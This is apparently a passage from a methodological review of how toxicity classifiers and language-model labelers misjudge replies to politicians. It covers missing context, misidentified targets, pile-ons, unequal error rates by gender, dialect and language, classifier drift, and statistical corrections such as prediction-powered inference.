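Even a classifier that understood language as well as a person does would misjudge some replies, because the information it needs is not in the text. The politician who receives a reply knows which post it answers, and may also know who sent it, what that person wrote yesterday, how many similar messages arrived that hour and what picture came with it.

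### The parent post

Perspective would give the reply "Good, I hope it happens soon" the same score under three different posts by a senator, though its meaning changes with each. The reply is friendly if she has announced that a children's hospital will open. It endorses violence if she has just reported that a caller threatened to burn her house down. It is ordinary political opposition if her post is about calls for her resignation.

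*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the parent post changes people's judgement. Two groups of crowd workers judged the same 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with three workers per group judging each comment. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the parent post and the title of the discussion. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments (5.2%). Most workers judged nine of these toxic only in the group that saw the parent post, and four only in the group that didn't.

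A change in five per cent of the labels is large here because few of the comments were toxic. Workers called 11 comments toxic without the parent post and 16 with it, and only seven were called toxic both times. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels made without the parent post would have an F1 of just 0.52 against the labels made with it. Some of the 13 changes must be due to chance, since different people judged the comments each time. A third group of workers, also judging without the parent post, would have shown how many.

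Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the test on 10,000 comments from news sites. About ten people had already rated each comment without its parent post, and five new raters now saw both. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of comments, almost the same share as before. One commenter asked whether someone was revealing their "innate bigotry and racism", in reply to a claim that a group of immigrants had ruined their own country's environment and were coming to do the same again. Seventy per cent of the raters who saw only the reply found it toxic, but none of those who also saw the claim did.

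Seeing the parent post made comments look more toxic in the Wikipedia experiment, but on the news sites the share of raters who said "toxic" fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Both results have other possible explanations. To make sure the parent post was read, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked workers whether it was more or less toxic than the comment, and the question may have prompted workers to look for toxicity. Xenos and colleagues compared a larger panel that did not see the parent post with a smaller one that did. If 3% of all raters would object to a comment, at least one of ten will object 26% of the time, but at least one of five only 14% of the time. The share would then fall to zero more often than it rose from zero, even if the parent post had no effect.

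It is harder to show that classifiers benefit from seeing the parent post. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave Perspective the parent post and the comment pasted together, its AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each test contained only about 30 toxic comments, so a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. Xenos and colleagues found that adding the parent post in this way reduced Perspective's error only on comments whose human rating shifted by at least 0.2 when people saw the parent post. These comments were too rare to affect the overall result. According to *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), context-aware models in earlier work did no better than others and sometimes did worse.

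Pasting is also crude because Perspective gives the combined text one score, so a calm reply to an abusive post may score high because of the abuse it answers. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long parent post placed first could leave the reply unscored. A language model can at least be told which of the two texts to judge.

Researchers may not need to show coders every parent post. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the comment alone, how much its rating would change in context, and it identified context-sensitive comments with an AUC of 0.80. A team could use such a model to decide which replies coders should read with the parent post. Neither experiment used replies to politicians, though. Short reactions such as "Good" or "About time" depend heavily on the post above them, so context could change far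 more than 5% of the labels in a collection with many such replies.

### Whom the hostility is aimed at

A hostile reply to a politician's post isn't always aimed at that politician. Hua, Ristenpart and Naaman (2020), in *Towards Measuring Adversarial Twitter Interactions against Candidates in the US Midterm Elections*, studied 1.7 million tweets involving 786 candidates for the House of Representatives in 2018. They looked for messages meant to hurt, embarrass or humiliate a particular person. They flagged every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.7, a threshold they chose using 100 hand-labelled tweets. Then they read samples of 100 flagged tweets to judge whether each tweet was hostile and whether the hostility was aimed at the candidate it replied to or mentioned.

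| 100 flagged tweets | Hostile to anyone | Hostile to the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to any candidate | 97 | 75 |
| Tweets that mention any candidate | 94 | 56 |
| Replies to Omar Navarro | 91 | 18 |

Nearly all the tweets Perspective flagged were hostile, but its scores didn't identify the target. Navarro, a Republican, was running against Maxine Waters, a well-known Democratic critic of President Trump, and many people attacked her in replies to him. Counting flagged replies would have put the abuse directed at Navarro at about five times its actual level.

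Hua and colleagues solved much of this problem with information about the sender. They counted a flagged tweet as aimed at a candidate only if its author leaned towards the other party. They inferred each user's party from the majority of three clues: the hashtags in the user's profile, which party's candidates the user retweeted, and the apparent party of the accounts the user followed or was followed by. This method assigned a party to 98% of users, and human raters agreed with 93 of the 100 labels they checked.

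With this rule, precision rose from 75% to 93% for replies and from 56% to 68% for mentions. The average number of hostile tweets per candidate fell by 36%. For Navarro and two other candidates with famous opponents, hostile tweets dropped from more than 9% of all replies and mentions to less than 1.5%.

The rule discards every attack from a candidate's own side. Of the flagged tweets that were really aimed at the candidate, it kept 92% of replies and 73% of mentions. It would be much less useful in a primary election, where the candidates and most of their critics belong to the same party, or in a country with many parties. It also can't recover hostile tweets that Perspective scored too low. In the sample used to choose the threshold, about four in ten hostile tweets scored below 0.7.

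These results matter for earlier counts of incivility towards politicians. Of the 16 million tweets that Theocharis and colleagues collected, about 4.8 million mentioned a member of Congress without replying to one of the member's tweets. If these mentions resembled those in 2018, much of the incivility was aimed at somebody else. That would be a serious problem for a study of how much abuse each politician receives, though not for a study of how unpleasant political discussion is to read.

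A reader who knows the target can also recognise hostility in ordinary words. Hua and colleagues searched for words that each candidate's opponents used unusually often in attacks. They started with users who had sent toxic tweets to the other party's candidates, then traced the words that those users and connected accounts used about a particular candidate. Of the 50 highest-ranked pairs of a candidate and a word, 21 led to hostile uses that a general classifier would be unlikely to recognise. One pair was Ilhan Omar and "brother", which referred to a false claim that she had married her brother. Perspective flagged only 21% of the 695 tweets containing that word that she received from Republican-leaning users.

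Duncan Hunter's case is less clear. He had blamed his wife for the embezzlement he was charged with, and 314 tweets to him used the word "wife" to criticise him for this. Perspective flagged 34% of the opponents' tweets that contained the word. Hua and colleagues count true information as hostile if someone shares it to hurt a candidate, but many political scientists would call at least some of these tweets fair criticism, so the unflagged ones aren't all errors.

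### Repeated messages, pile-ons and implied threats

Some abuse is visible only across several messages. One user in the 2018 collection sent Nancy Pelosi 18 tweets reading "this is disgusting, a horror. Resign!" A study would count either all 18 as hostile or none, depending on whether that text scores above the threshold, and neither count would show that one person sent them all.

In a pile-on, or "dogpile", many people each send a message or two. *The View from the Other Side* (2017), a study of the online forum Kotaku in Action, describes how a person who receives a flood of messages can feel threatened even if no single message is seriously threatening. The senders may not realise the effect, because they can't always see what others have sent.

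Scores for single messages can make a pile-on look like an improvement in civility. Suppose a senator's post normally draws 50 replies, five of them hostile, so the hostile share is 10%. One day another 400 people write "Very disappointing. Please step down." All 400 get low scores, so the hostile share falls to about 1% and the average toxicity score falls too.

When 400 constituents ask a senator to step down, they may just be taking part in democracy. Hua and colleagues likewise note that people may repeat a legitimate demand many times. Researchers therefore have to say what would make a large number of critical replies harassment, such as a few accounts posting most of them. They can check for that without a better classifier if they have kept the account names and times of the replies.

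Whether a reply is a threat can depend on who sent it and what happens later. Cesar Sayoc, who mailed bombs to prominent critics of President Trump in 2018, had tweeted "Nice home in Cambridge see you soon" at Senator Elizabeth Warren a month earlier. None of the bombs went to Warren, but Hua and colleagues think the tweet was probably a threat. A coder who didn't know the sender might read it as friendly. Replies that publish private details are also hard to judge from the text alone. "The senator's daughter gets off the number 14 bus at a quarter past three" contains no rude words, and its danger depends on who reads it.

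Counts of this kind of conduct are harder to find than examples. Hua and colleagues divide hostile behaviour towards candidates into name-calling, threats, discrediting information, attacks on identity and repeated messages, based partly on what victims had reported in earlier research. They give examples of each type but no counts. They also point out that raters can't recognise repetition if they see one message at a time, as they do in most labelling tasks.

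Hand-coding can't catch abuse that a classifier has already filtered out. The Irish Examiner's *Women in politics targeted with more personal, sexualised attacks* describes a project in which researchers hand-coded nearly 2,700 replies to candidates, all of which had received an automated tool's highest toxicity scores. Women received 71% of these replies, which were often sexist or sexual or told them to be silent. This is good evidence about the content of blatant abuse, but the coders never saw low-scoring threats or pile-ons of mild messages.

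*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that classifiers should stop treating toxicity as a property of isolated text, and defines it as a breach of norms that causes stress to a particular audience in a particular context. This makes context part of what is measured rather than an extra clue. The definition fits pile-ons and implied threats much better than Perspective's does, but it is much harder to apply, because researchers who download a million replies have no record of how the politicians felt. A score for the text alone is easier to repeat and compare, and may be enough for a study of how people word their replies.

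### A detector in use: ParityBOT

*Women, politics and Twitter* (Cuthberston, Kearney and colleagues, 2019) describes ParityBOT, a Twitter account that responded to abuse of women candidates. The program collected English-language tweets that mentioned the candidates and scored each one with Perspective. When a score passed the threshold, the bot posted a "positivitweet", usually a line of encouragement or a fact about women in politics, written by volunteers. The team had considered combining 24 scores from three tools, but Perspective's toxicity score alone did almost as well on about 20,000 labelled tweets.

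The thresholds depended mainly on how much the bot could post. In the 2019 election in the Canadian province of Alberta, the threshold started at 0.5, but this triggered too many messages for Twitter's limits and the team's supply, so the team raised it to 0.8 after a day. Comer, Work and colleagues (2021) report in *#ContextMatters* thresholds of up to 0.95 in Canada's federal election, 0.9 in New Zealand's 2020 election and 0.99 in the 2020 US election. Of 12.2 million tweets to American candidates, 12,455 passed 0.99 and 348,315 passed 0.9, 28 times as many.

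Such strict thresholds should have made false alarms rare, but when three reviewers checked 355 of the 4,575 tweets that the bot had flagged in New Zealand, they called only 52% of them toxic. Hua and colleagues used a lower threshold of 0.7 and found that about 95% of flagged tweets were hostile. Much of the gap is probably due to the instructions, which told the New Zealand reviewers to call a tweet toxic only if they felt quite certain. The reviewers also agreed poorly on the 55 tweets that all three read, with a kappa of 0.22. Two of the three did not call a tweet toxic when it told Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern to "fuck off". Other tweets that they did not call toxic insulted voters or fellow users instead of a candidate, so the reviewers may have taken the target into account.

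The bot also missed insulting nicknames. Opponents called Canada's environment minister, Catherine McKenna, "Climate Barbie", called Ardern "Cindy" and deliberately mispronounced Kamala Harris's name as "Commala". On its own, "Climate Barbie" gets a toxicity score of 0.06.

| Politician and nickname | Tweets with the nickname | Of these, scored above 0.9 | All tweets to her scored above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
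| McKenna, "Climate Barbie" | 471 | 24 | 1,113 |
| Ardern, "Cindy" | 685 | 24 | 2,475 |
| Harris, "Commala" | 589 | 14 | 97,330 |

Comer and colleagues treat the unflagged tweets as potentially hateful tweets that the bot missed. Their number is an upper limit on the hateful tweets missed, because some people used the nicknames only to criticise the nicknames themselves, and "Cindy" is also an ordinary name. If every unflagged tweet was hostile, including them would add 40% to McKenna's count and 27% to Ardern's, but less than 1% to Harris's. A missing nickname can therefore distort a comparison between politicians far more than it distorts a total.

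These errors did little harm to the bot's main purpose. A false alarm made it send an unnecessary kind message, and a missed insult meant it sent one fewer. Cuthberston and colleagues interviewed five people involved in government, one of whom said the bot showed "that there were people watching". The errors are more serious when the flags are used as statistics on abuse. For Canada's federal election, the two papers report different totals of toxic tweets, 9,987 and 3,381, from the same 228,255 tweets. Changes to the threshold during the campaign may explain the difference, but neither paper says so.

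### Speech, images and replies without a score

Perspective scores only text, so researchers who study video must first transcribe the speech. Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, transcribed 51,680 political videos with Whisper, a speech recognition program, and scored the transcripts with Perspective. The videos were posts rather than replies, but people also answer politicians with videos.

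Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) report that a manual check of their toxicity scores reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Their appendix, *Manual validation of toxicity detection*, describes this as the agreement between the two people who labelled 100 random videos, which suggests that it doesn't measure how well Perspective matched them. Perspective's accuracy against their final labels was 92%. The researchers used the median score as the cut-off, so Perspective must have called about half the videos toxic, and an accuracy of 92% would then give a kappa of about 0.84 between Perspective and the final labels. Either kappa shows good agreement, but on a sample where people also called about half the videos toxic. Perspective's precision would be lower on a set of replies where one in five is uncivil.

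The check also covers only words, because the two people judged the spoken content in the transcripts. Missing a sneer, a mocking imitation or an altered photograph would not have counted against Perspective.

Biswas and colleagues also compared transcripts with captions, the short texts that people type under their videos, for 300 random videos (*Toxicity detection using video captions vs. transcripts*, Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin, 2025). The main article says that transcripts showed higher toxicity in "56.2% more cases", but the reported effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.12, implies a smaller difference. A random transcript outscores a random caption about 56% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference. For severe toxicity, the figure was about 73%. Many captions consisted only of hashtags such as "#vote2024", so a researcher who scored captions would often have had nothing to measure.

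Images cause the same problem in replies. "Thinking of you, Senator" seems kind until the reader sees the attached photograph of a noose. Perspective, a text classifier, would score only the four words, and it returns no score for a reply without any text. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* notes that adding the image significantly improves the detection of toxic memes.

Studies usually leave out posts that have no score. The tweets without scores in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* were mainly those with no text, such as bare links, and in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* they were either images alone or in a language that Perspective didn't support. Leaving these posts out biases the estimated rate of hostility unless they are about as hostile as the rest. Suppose a politician receives 900 written replies, 180 of them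 hostile, and 100 replies that are only images, 60 of them hostile. The rate is 20% among the scored replies but 24% among all 1,000. Researchers can estimate the difference by having people label a small sample of the replies without scores.

Other replies disappear before anyone collects them. Social Media Lab's *Toxicity Analysis of a Twitter Thread* followed 298,172 replies to the tweet in which President Trump announced that he had COVID-19. Twelve days later, 96% of the English replies were still available. The 691 that Twitter had blocked had an average toxicity score of 0.82, compared with 0.34 for those still online. Replies from accounts that Twitter had since suspended averaged 0.40.

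The 691 blocked replies were so few that putting them back would raise the average score of the English replies by only about 0.001. But a study of the worst abuse could lose a large part of its material without them, because they were much more toxic than the rest. Anyone who rebuilds the collection from the published list of tweet IDs can't recover blocked or deleted tweets. Even the original collection would lack any reply that Twitter removed before the researchers downloaded the thread. Researchers who study threats therefore need to collect replies as they arrive and ask the politicians' offices for messages that the platform has already taken down.

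## When classifier errors change a study's conclusions

A study can reach the right conclusion with a classifier that makes many mistakes if the error rates are the same in every group the study compares. Equal error rates make a difference between two groups look smaller than it is. Unequal error rates can create a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse it, as happened when Perspective scored PBS as less civil than MSNBC.

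### How unequal errors create a false gap

Suppose 18% of replies to both male and female state legislators are uncivil. A classifier wrongly flags 5% of the civil replies in each group. It catches 61% of the uncivil replies to men but only 45% of those to women, perhaps because people insult women in words that were rare in its training data. Out of 1,000 replies to men, it flags about 110 of the 180 uncivil ones and 41 of the 820 civil ones, or 15.1% in total. Out of 1,000 replies to women, it flags 81 uncivil ones and 41 civil ones, or 12.2%. A researcher who counted flags would report that men receive almost a quarter more incivility than women. With 1,000 replies per group, this gap falls just short of statistical significance. With 10,000 per group, it is almost six standard errors from zero.

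The share of replies that a classifier flags depends on its error rates and on how much incivility there is:

$$q=\text{TPR}\times p+\text{FPR}\times(1-p)$$

Here *q* is the share of replies that the classifier flags and *p* is the share that human coders would call uncivil. TPR is the true positive rate, or recall, and FPR is the false positive rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their flagged shares is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a recall of 61% and a false positive rate of 5%, the flagged gap is 56% of the true gap. The table applies the formula to four cases in which 18% of replies to men are uncivil, recall for men is 61%, and the false positive rate is 5% for both groups.

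| Uncivil replies to women | Recall for women | Flagged, men | Flagged, women | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 61% | 15.1% | 15.1% | None |
| 24% | 61% | 15.1% | 18.4% | The gap shrinks by almost half |
| 18% | 45% | 15.1% | 12.2% | A false gap appears |
| 24% | 45% | 15.1% | 14.6% | The gap reverses |

Differences between groups in the false positive rate distort comparisons more than equal differences in recall, because most replies are civil. If 18% of replies are uncivil, an extra percentage point of recall raises the share of replies flagged by 0.18 points, while an extra point of false positive rate raises it by 0.82. A classifier with the same recall for both groups would produce the same false gap of 2.9 points if it wrongly flagged 5% of civil replies to women and 8.5% of those to men.

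Researchers who know the error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

$$p=\frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For men this gives (0.151 − 0.05)/(0.61 − 0.05), and for women (0.122 − 0.05)/(0.45 − 0.05). Both equal 0.18, the true share. But the correction works only with each group's own recall. A researcher who validated the classifier on a mixed sample would find an average recall of 53% and might apply it to everyone. The corrected shares would then be 21% for men and 15% for women, a false gap twice as large as the one in the raw counts.

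The formula is also unreliable when incivility is rare. If 3% of replies are uncivil, a classifier with a recall of 61% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 6.7% of all replies. A researcher who estimated the false positive rate at 6% from a validation sample would get a corrected share of 1.2%, and an estimate of 7% would give a negative number. Measuring a false positive rate of 5% to within one point takes about 1,800 civil replies. The result is also unstable when recall is barely higher than the false positive rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Error rates from one platform or year may not hold for another.

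### Why high accuracy is no protection

Misclassification can exaggerate an effect as well as weaken it, though many researchers believe it can only weaken one, so that any effect they detect must be real. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, explain that this belief holds for a simple regression with one explanatory variable and errors unrelated to anything else in the study. With several explanatory variables, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can push an estimate away from zero. A study of whether uncivil replies drive legislators out of office could therefore overstate or understate the effect if it controlled for other variables, such as how many replies each legislator received.

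TeBlunthuis and colleagues showed how classifier errors can change a study's conclusions, using 448,000 news-site comments that Jigsaw had released with human labels. Perspective performed very well on these comments, with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. But it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the comment disclosed someone's racial or ethnic identity, although the correlation was only 0.12. The researchers then used the same regression with each set of labels to test whether toxic comments received more or fewer likes. With Perspective's labels, toxicity had a small negative relationship with likes. This result came from Perspective's errors, since there was no detectable relationship with the human labels.

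Jigsaw may have trained Perspective on these comments, so its errors on replies to politicians are probably larger. Studies seldom correct for such errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Although 85% reported figures such as precision and recall, only one used a method to correct for errors.

### Errors that depend on the politician

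*An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on political replies. It tested Perspective on a million tweets directed at state legislators in all 50 states in January 2021. Perspective was better at predicting toxicity towards men than towards women, and its performance also varied by race. These differences matter because many studies of online abuse compare these groups. The data cover only one month, which was unusual because it included the storming of the US Capitol.

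Worse performance for women could bias a comparison in either direction. Studies will understate the abuse women receive if Perspective misses more of it, and overstate it if Perspective raises more false alarms on tweets to women. Researchers therefore need recall and the false positive rate separately for each group, because single figures such as F1 combine both kinds of error and change with the base rate.

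Two other studies of tweets to legislators do show the direction of the bias. Theocharis and colleagues' classifier missed more of the uncivil tweets to women than to men, and Jarman's classifiers wrongly flagged more tweets to men. Both errors make men appear to receive more hostility, relative to women, than they do.

The classifier in Theocharis and colleagues' study caught 62% of uncivil tweets to men but only 54% of those to women, a gap large enough to hide a real difference in incivility. Suppose that 18% of tweets to men and 21% of tweets to women were uncivil, and that the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of civil tweets to either group. It would then have flagged about 15.3% of tweets to each group. The study's finding of no clear difference is therefore compatible with the share of uncivil tweets being about a sixth higher for women than for men.

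Research on candidates faces the same risk. *Research and Scholarship*, a page from the Center for American Women and Politics at Rutgers University, reports a comparison of toxicity scores for replies to 2020 US House candidates. After controlling for party, incumbency and open seats, replies to white women were less likely to be toxic than replies to white men. Replies to minority women and minority men were about equally likely to be toxic, and both were more likely to be toxic than replies to white candidates. These differences may be real, but classifier errors could also produce them. A classifier that scored insults to women too low could produce the gap between white women and white men, and one that scored words for racial groups too high could produce the gap between minority and white candidates. Human labels for a random sample of replies to each of the four groups would show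 how much of the pattern came from the classifier.

### Errors that depend on dialect and language

Classifier errors can also depend on who writes the reply. Sap and others (2019) found that academic classifiers were more likely to flag African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and Hartmann and colleagues report the same pattern for Perspective. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) found that Perspective's scores for tweets differed significantly by the user's age and race. Tweets with slang and other features of African American English received higher scores.

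The training labels may explain part of this. In a 2021 study of raters' attitudes, Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for posts in African American English agreed more closely with white raters' judgements than with Black raters'. These studies tested older versions of Perspective, which Jigsaw has since retrained, so they are better evidence of how the problem arises than of its current size.

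With such a bias, a legislator whose district has many speakers of the dialect would seem to receive more abusive replies than one whose district has few. The first legislator's constituents would also seem less civil than they are.

The effect of language can be much larger. Nogara and colleagues scored about 2.7 million random tweets from eleven European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. To check whether German speakers simply write ruder tweets, the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median German tweet scored 0.085 higher than its translation. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English.

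A machine translator may leave out swear words, which would make the English versions milder, but Italian tweets scored almost the same after translation into English. Italian tweets translated into German also gave results similar to those for the German originals. More than 10% of the German scores were repeats of a few values, identical to eight decimal places, which suggests a fault in the model. The same pattern appeared in German summaries of Wikipedia articles, which contain little incivility.

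Nogara and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the gap between its German and English scores, and conclude that the bias is worst for toxic tweets. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the English scores were close to zero. The gap is therefore nearly the same number as the German score, and the two would correlate strongly whatever the cause. The study also had no human labels, so it shows that Perspective scores the two languages differently but not how accurate it is in either.

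The result casts doubt on any comparison of incivility between countries that relies on raw Perspective scores. Nogara and colleagues point to a study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, which found that German and Portuguese messages were more toxic than English ones. Comparisons within German are safer because the bias affects both sides, but they still depend on it affecting both equally. The bias can also lower scores outside English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

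### How the word "you" created a trend

Language models can also make unequal errors. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared language model labels with human labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Most comments had four or more crowd raters, and the researchers counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. By that rule, 7.6% of comments were toxic. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the same question as the raters.

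Haiku often treated direct address as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that raters judged harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, checked against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

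This error created a trend because people use "you" more often deep in a conversation, where they are answering one another. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that opened a thread contained such a word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. By the human labels, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, but by Haiku's labels it rose by 0.93 points. A researcher using Haiku would conclude that conversations become more hostile as they go on.

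Yue and Vance tested the explanation in two ways. When they compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the false rise disappeared. They also took a 5% sample, rewrote the comments containing "you" in the third person and had Haiku relabel them. This removed 67% of the false rise overall, and all of it when they compared comments only with others in the same thread. No human judged the rewritten comments, so the researchers had to assume the original labels still applied.

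The evidence suggests that the model was wrong rather than the raters, although addressing someone directly can be a way of attacking them. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or anything similar, Haiku flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those that used it four or more times. Raters who saw the parent post, and so knew whom a reply was addressing, also found no rise with depth.

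The false rise grew when the researchers tried to correct it by telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, by letting it reason at length before answering, or by showing it the parent post. Showing the parent post increased the false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points a level. Matching the number of flagged comments to the number that raters called toxic reduced the false rise, but the models still differed. It was then 0.39 points a level for Haiku, 0.49 for the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, between 0.18 and 0.26 for four open models, and indistinguishable from zero for Google's Gemma.

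Yue and Vance also proved that agreement with human labels can't rule out such a distortion. Cohen's kappa depends on how many errors a classifier makes, not on which comments they affect, so a classifier that spreads its false alarms evenly can have the same kappa as one that makes just as many but concentrates them on deep replies. On these comments, a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the raters did could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

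The paper gives a small example with more ordinary figures. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and a classifier catches 80% of the toxic ones. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the start of a thread, and that rate rises by one percentage point with each level of depth. Its kappa is 0.58, which many researchers would accept, but the toxic share appears to rise by 0.9 percentage points per level.

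In Yue and Vance's tests, classifiers with a kappa of 0.6 or more never reversed a trend or created a significant one. Haiku's kappa on the news comments was about 0.25, compared with 0.43 for a single rater, so an ordinary validation study would have shown that it was a poor substitute for the raters, but not that its errors produced a trend. Kappa was also a poor guide to choosing between similar options. Of four prompts for Haiku, the one with the highest kappa had a larger false rise than the original prompt.

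Correcting for overall error rates did not help either. Dividing Haiku's trend by TPR − FPR, as the correction formula implies, raised it from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. Applying one recall to both men and women fails in the same way, and here the failure appears in real data.

These were English-language news comments, not replies to politicians. On Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, Haiku also flagged harmless comments more often if they contained "you". The difference was 3 to 8 points when the question matched the forum's own labels, usually too small to create a false trend. The only commercial models in the study were Claude models.

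Even so, this error could easily matter in political replies, because people address some politicians directly and talk about others. On the news comments, Haiku wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless comments without "you" and 29% of those with it. Suppose the same rates applied to replies to two senators, and that "you" appeared in 30% of civil replies to the first and 60% of those to the second. Haiku would wrongly flag about 17% of civil replies to the first and 22% of those to the second. If 18% of the replies to each were uncivil, this would add a false gap of about four percentage points between their measured incivility rates. A similar gap could appear between direct replies and posts that merely mention a politician.

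Researchers can check for such errors by comparing how often the classifier flags replies in each group that coders called civil. Yue and Vance call this a placebo statistic, because the groups should show no difference. A gap clearly larger than the one a single human rater produces indicates that the classifier's false alarm rate differs between the groups.

Their results are more reassuring about older research. Detoxify, their stand-in for Perspective, created no rise in toxicity with depth, but it did exaggerate how much toxicity spreads from a comment to its replies. By the human labels, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.4 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one. Detoxify's labels gave a ratio of 3.4 at a common threshold.

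### When the classifier changes during a study

A study may also compare two periods, and error rates can differ between them if the company has updated the classifier. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later version of Perspective rated half as many texts in *RealToxicityPrompts* as toxic. The creators of that collection had included 25,000 texts from each quarter of Perspective's scale. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored it again in February 2023, only 5,228 texts remained in the top quarter, and 48,600 fell in the bottom one.

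The drift also changed the results of comparisons. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, used Perspective to score the text that 37 models produced. HELM was only about six months old when the researchers rescored that text, but the toxicity scores of 13 models changed, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. HELM had scored models as they were added, so it had in effect compared them using different versions of Perspective.

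Researchers who score replies to politicians month by month run the same risk that the classifier will change between batches. They can avoid it by scoring the whole collection at one time. If a study must score replies as they arrive, Pozzobon and colleagues' advice for benchmarks works equally well here, which is to rescore a fixed set of texts with each new batch. If the scores for those texts change, the classifier has changed.

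The texts in this test were web sentences and the output of language models, so the drift may have been larger or smaller for political replies. Pozzobon and colleagues found that scores for threats shifted about twice as much as scores for toxicity, so a study of threats against politicians would have been especially vulnerable to this drift.

An LLM labeler can drift too, although some runs are stable. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label the 5% sample again in a later batch, 2.4% of its flags changed, and the trend with reply depth moved by only 0.02 points per level. That is little evidence of what happens when a company replaces a model with a newer one.

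### Combining human and machine labels

A researcher can correct for unequal errors without knowing what causes them. The method is to have people label a random sample of the same replies that the classifier has labelled, and to use the differences between the two sets of labels to adjust the classifier's totals. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general version with valid confidence intervals and no assumptions about the classifier. For the share of uncivil replies, the estimate is

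$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the share that the classifier flags among *N* replies without human labels. The second is the average of *y* − *f* across *n* hand-labelled replies, where *y* is the coder's label and *f* is the classifier's, each 1 for uncivil and 0 for civil. Suppose the classifier flags 12.2% of 100,000 replies to women legislators. Coders read another 1,000, chosen at random, and label 178 uncivil, while the classifier flags 125 of them. The classifier's rate is 5.3 points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 17.5%. The researcher then corrects the estimate for men separately in the same way, so unequal recall no longer biases the comparison.

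The main requirement is that the classifier must not have learned from the hand-labelled replies. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that poor predictions only make the method less efficient, but that its validity depends on predictions made independently of the labelled data. A classifier does unusually well on its own training texts, so the correction would be too small. Theocharis and colleagues partly trained their classifier on their 4,000 hand-labelled tweets, so they could not simply have reused those labels for the correction. Tuning a threshold or prompt on the labelled replies causes the same problem.

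In its original form, the method can also be less precise than using the hand labels alone. If 3% of replies are uncivil, most of the replies flagged by a classifier with a recall of 61% and a false positive rate of 5% are false alarms, which add noise to the correction. The original method would then need about twice as many hand labels to be as precise as a simple count of the coders' labels. *PPI++* (2023), a later version, gives the classifier's labels less weight when they are less informative, so the result should never be less precise than using the hand labels alone.

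### How many hand labels a comparison takes

The number of hand labels a study needs depends mostly on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb for the tuned method. If the classifier's labels explain a share *R*² of the variation in the coders' labels, using the classifier's labels reduces the number of hand labels needed by about that share. This assumes that machine-labelled replies far outnumber hand-labelled ones.

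If 18% of replies are uncivil, a classifier with 61% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an *R*² of about 0.36. With 45% recall, *R*² falls to 0.22. The next table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to a comparison of men and women legislators at both recall levels. It gives the number of hand labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level.

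| True shares of uncivil replies (men and women) | Hand labels only, per group | Hand and machine labels, hand labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18% and 24% | 720 | 510 |
| 18% and 21% | 2,730 | 1,940 |

Even with millions of machine labels, the classifier saves the coders just under a third of their work. With an *R*² of 0.9, it would save them about 90%. Halving the difference to be detected almost quadruples the number of hand labels needed. Detecting a difference of one or two points between groups therefore takes many thousands of hand labels, a much better classifier, or both.

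### Corrections for regressions and uneven samples

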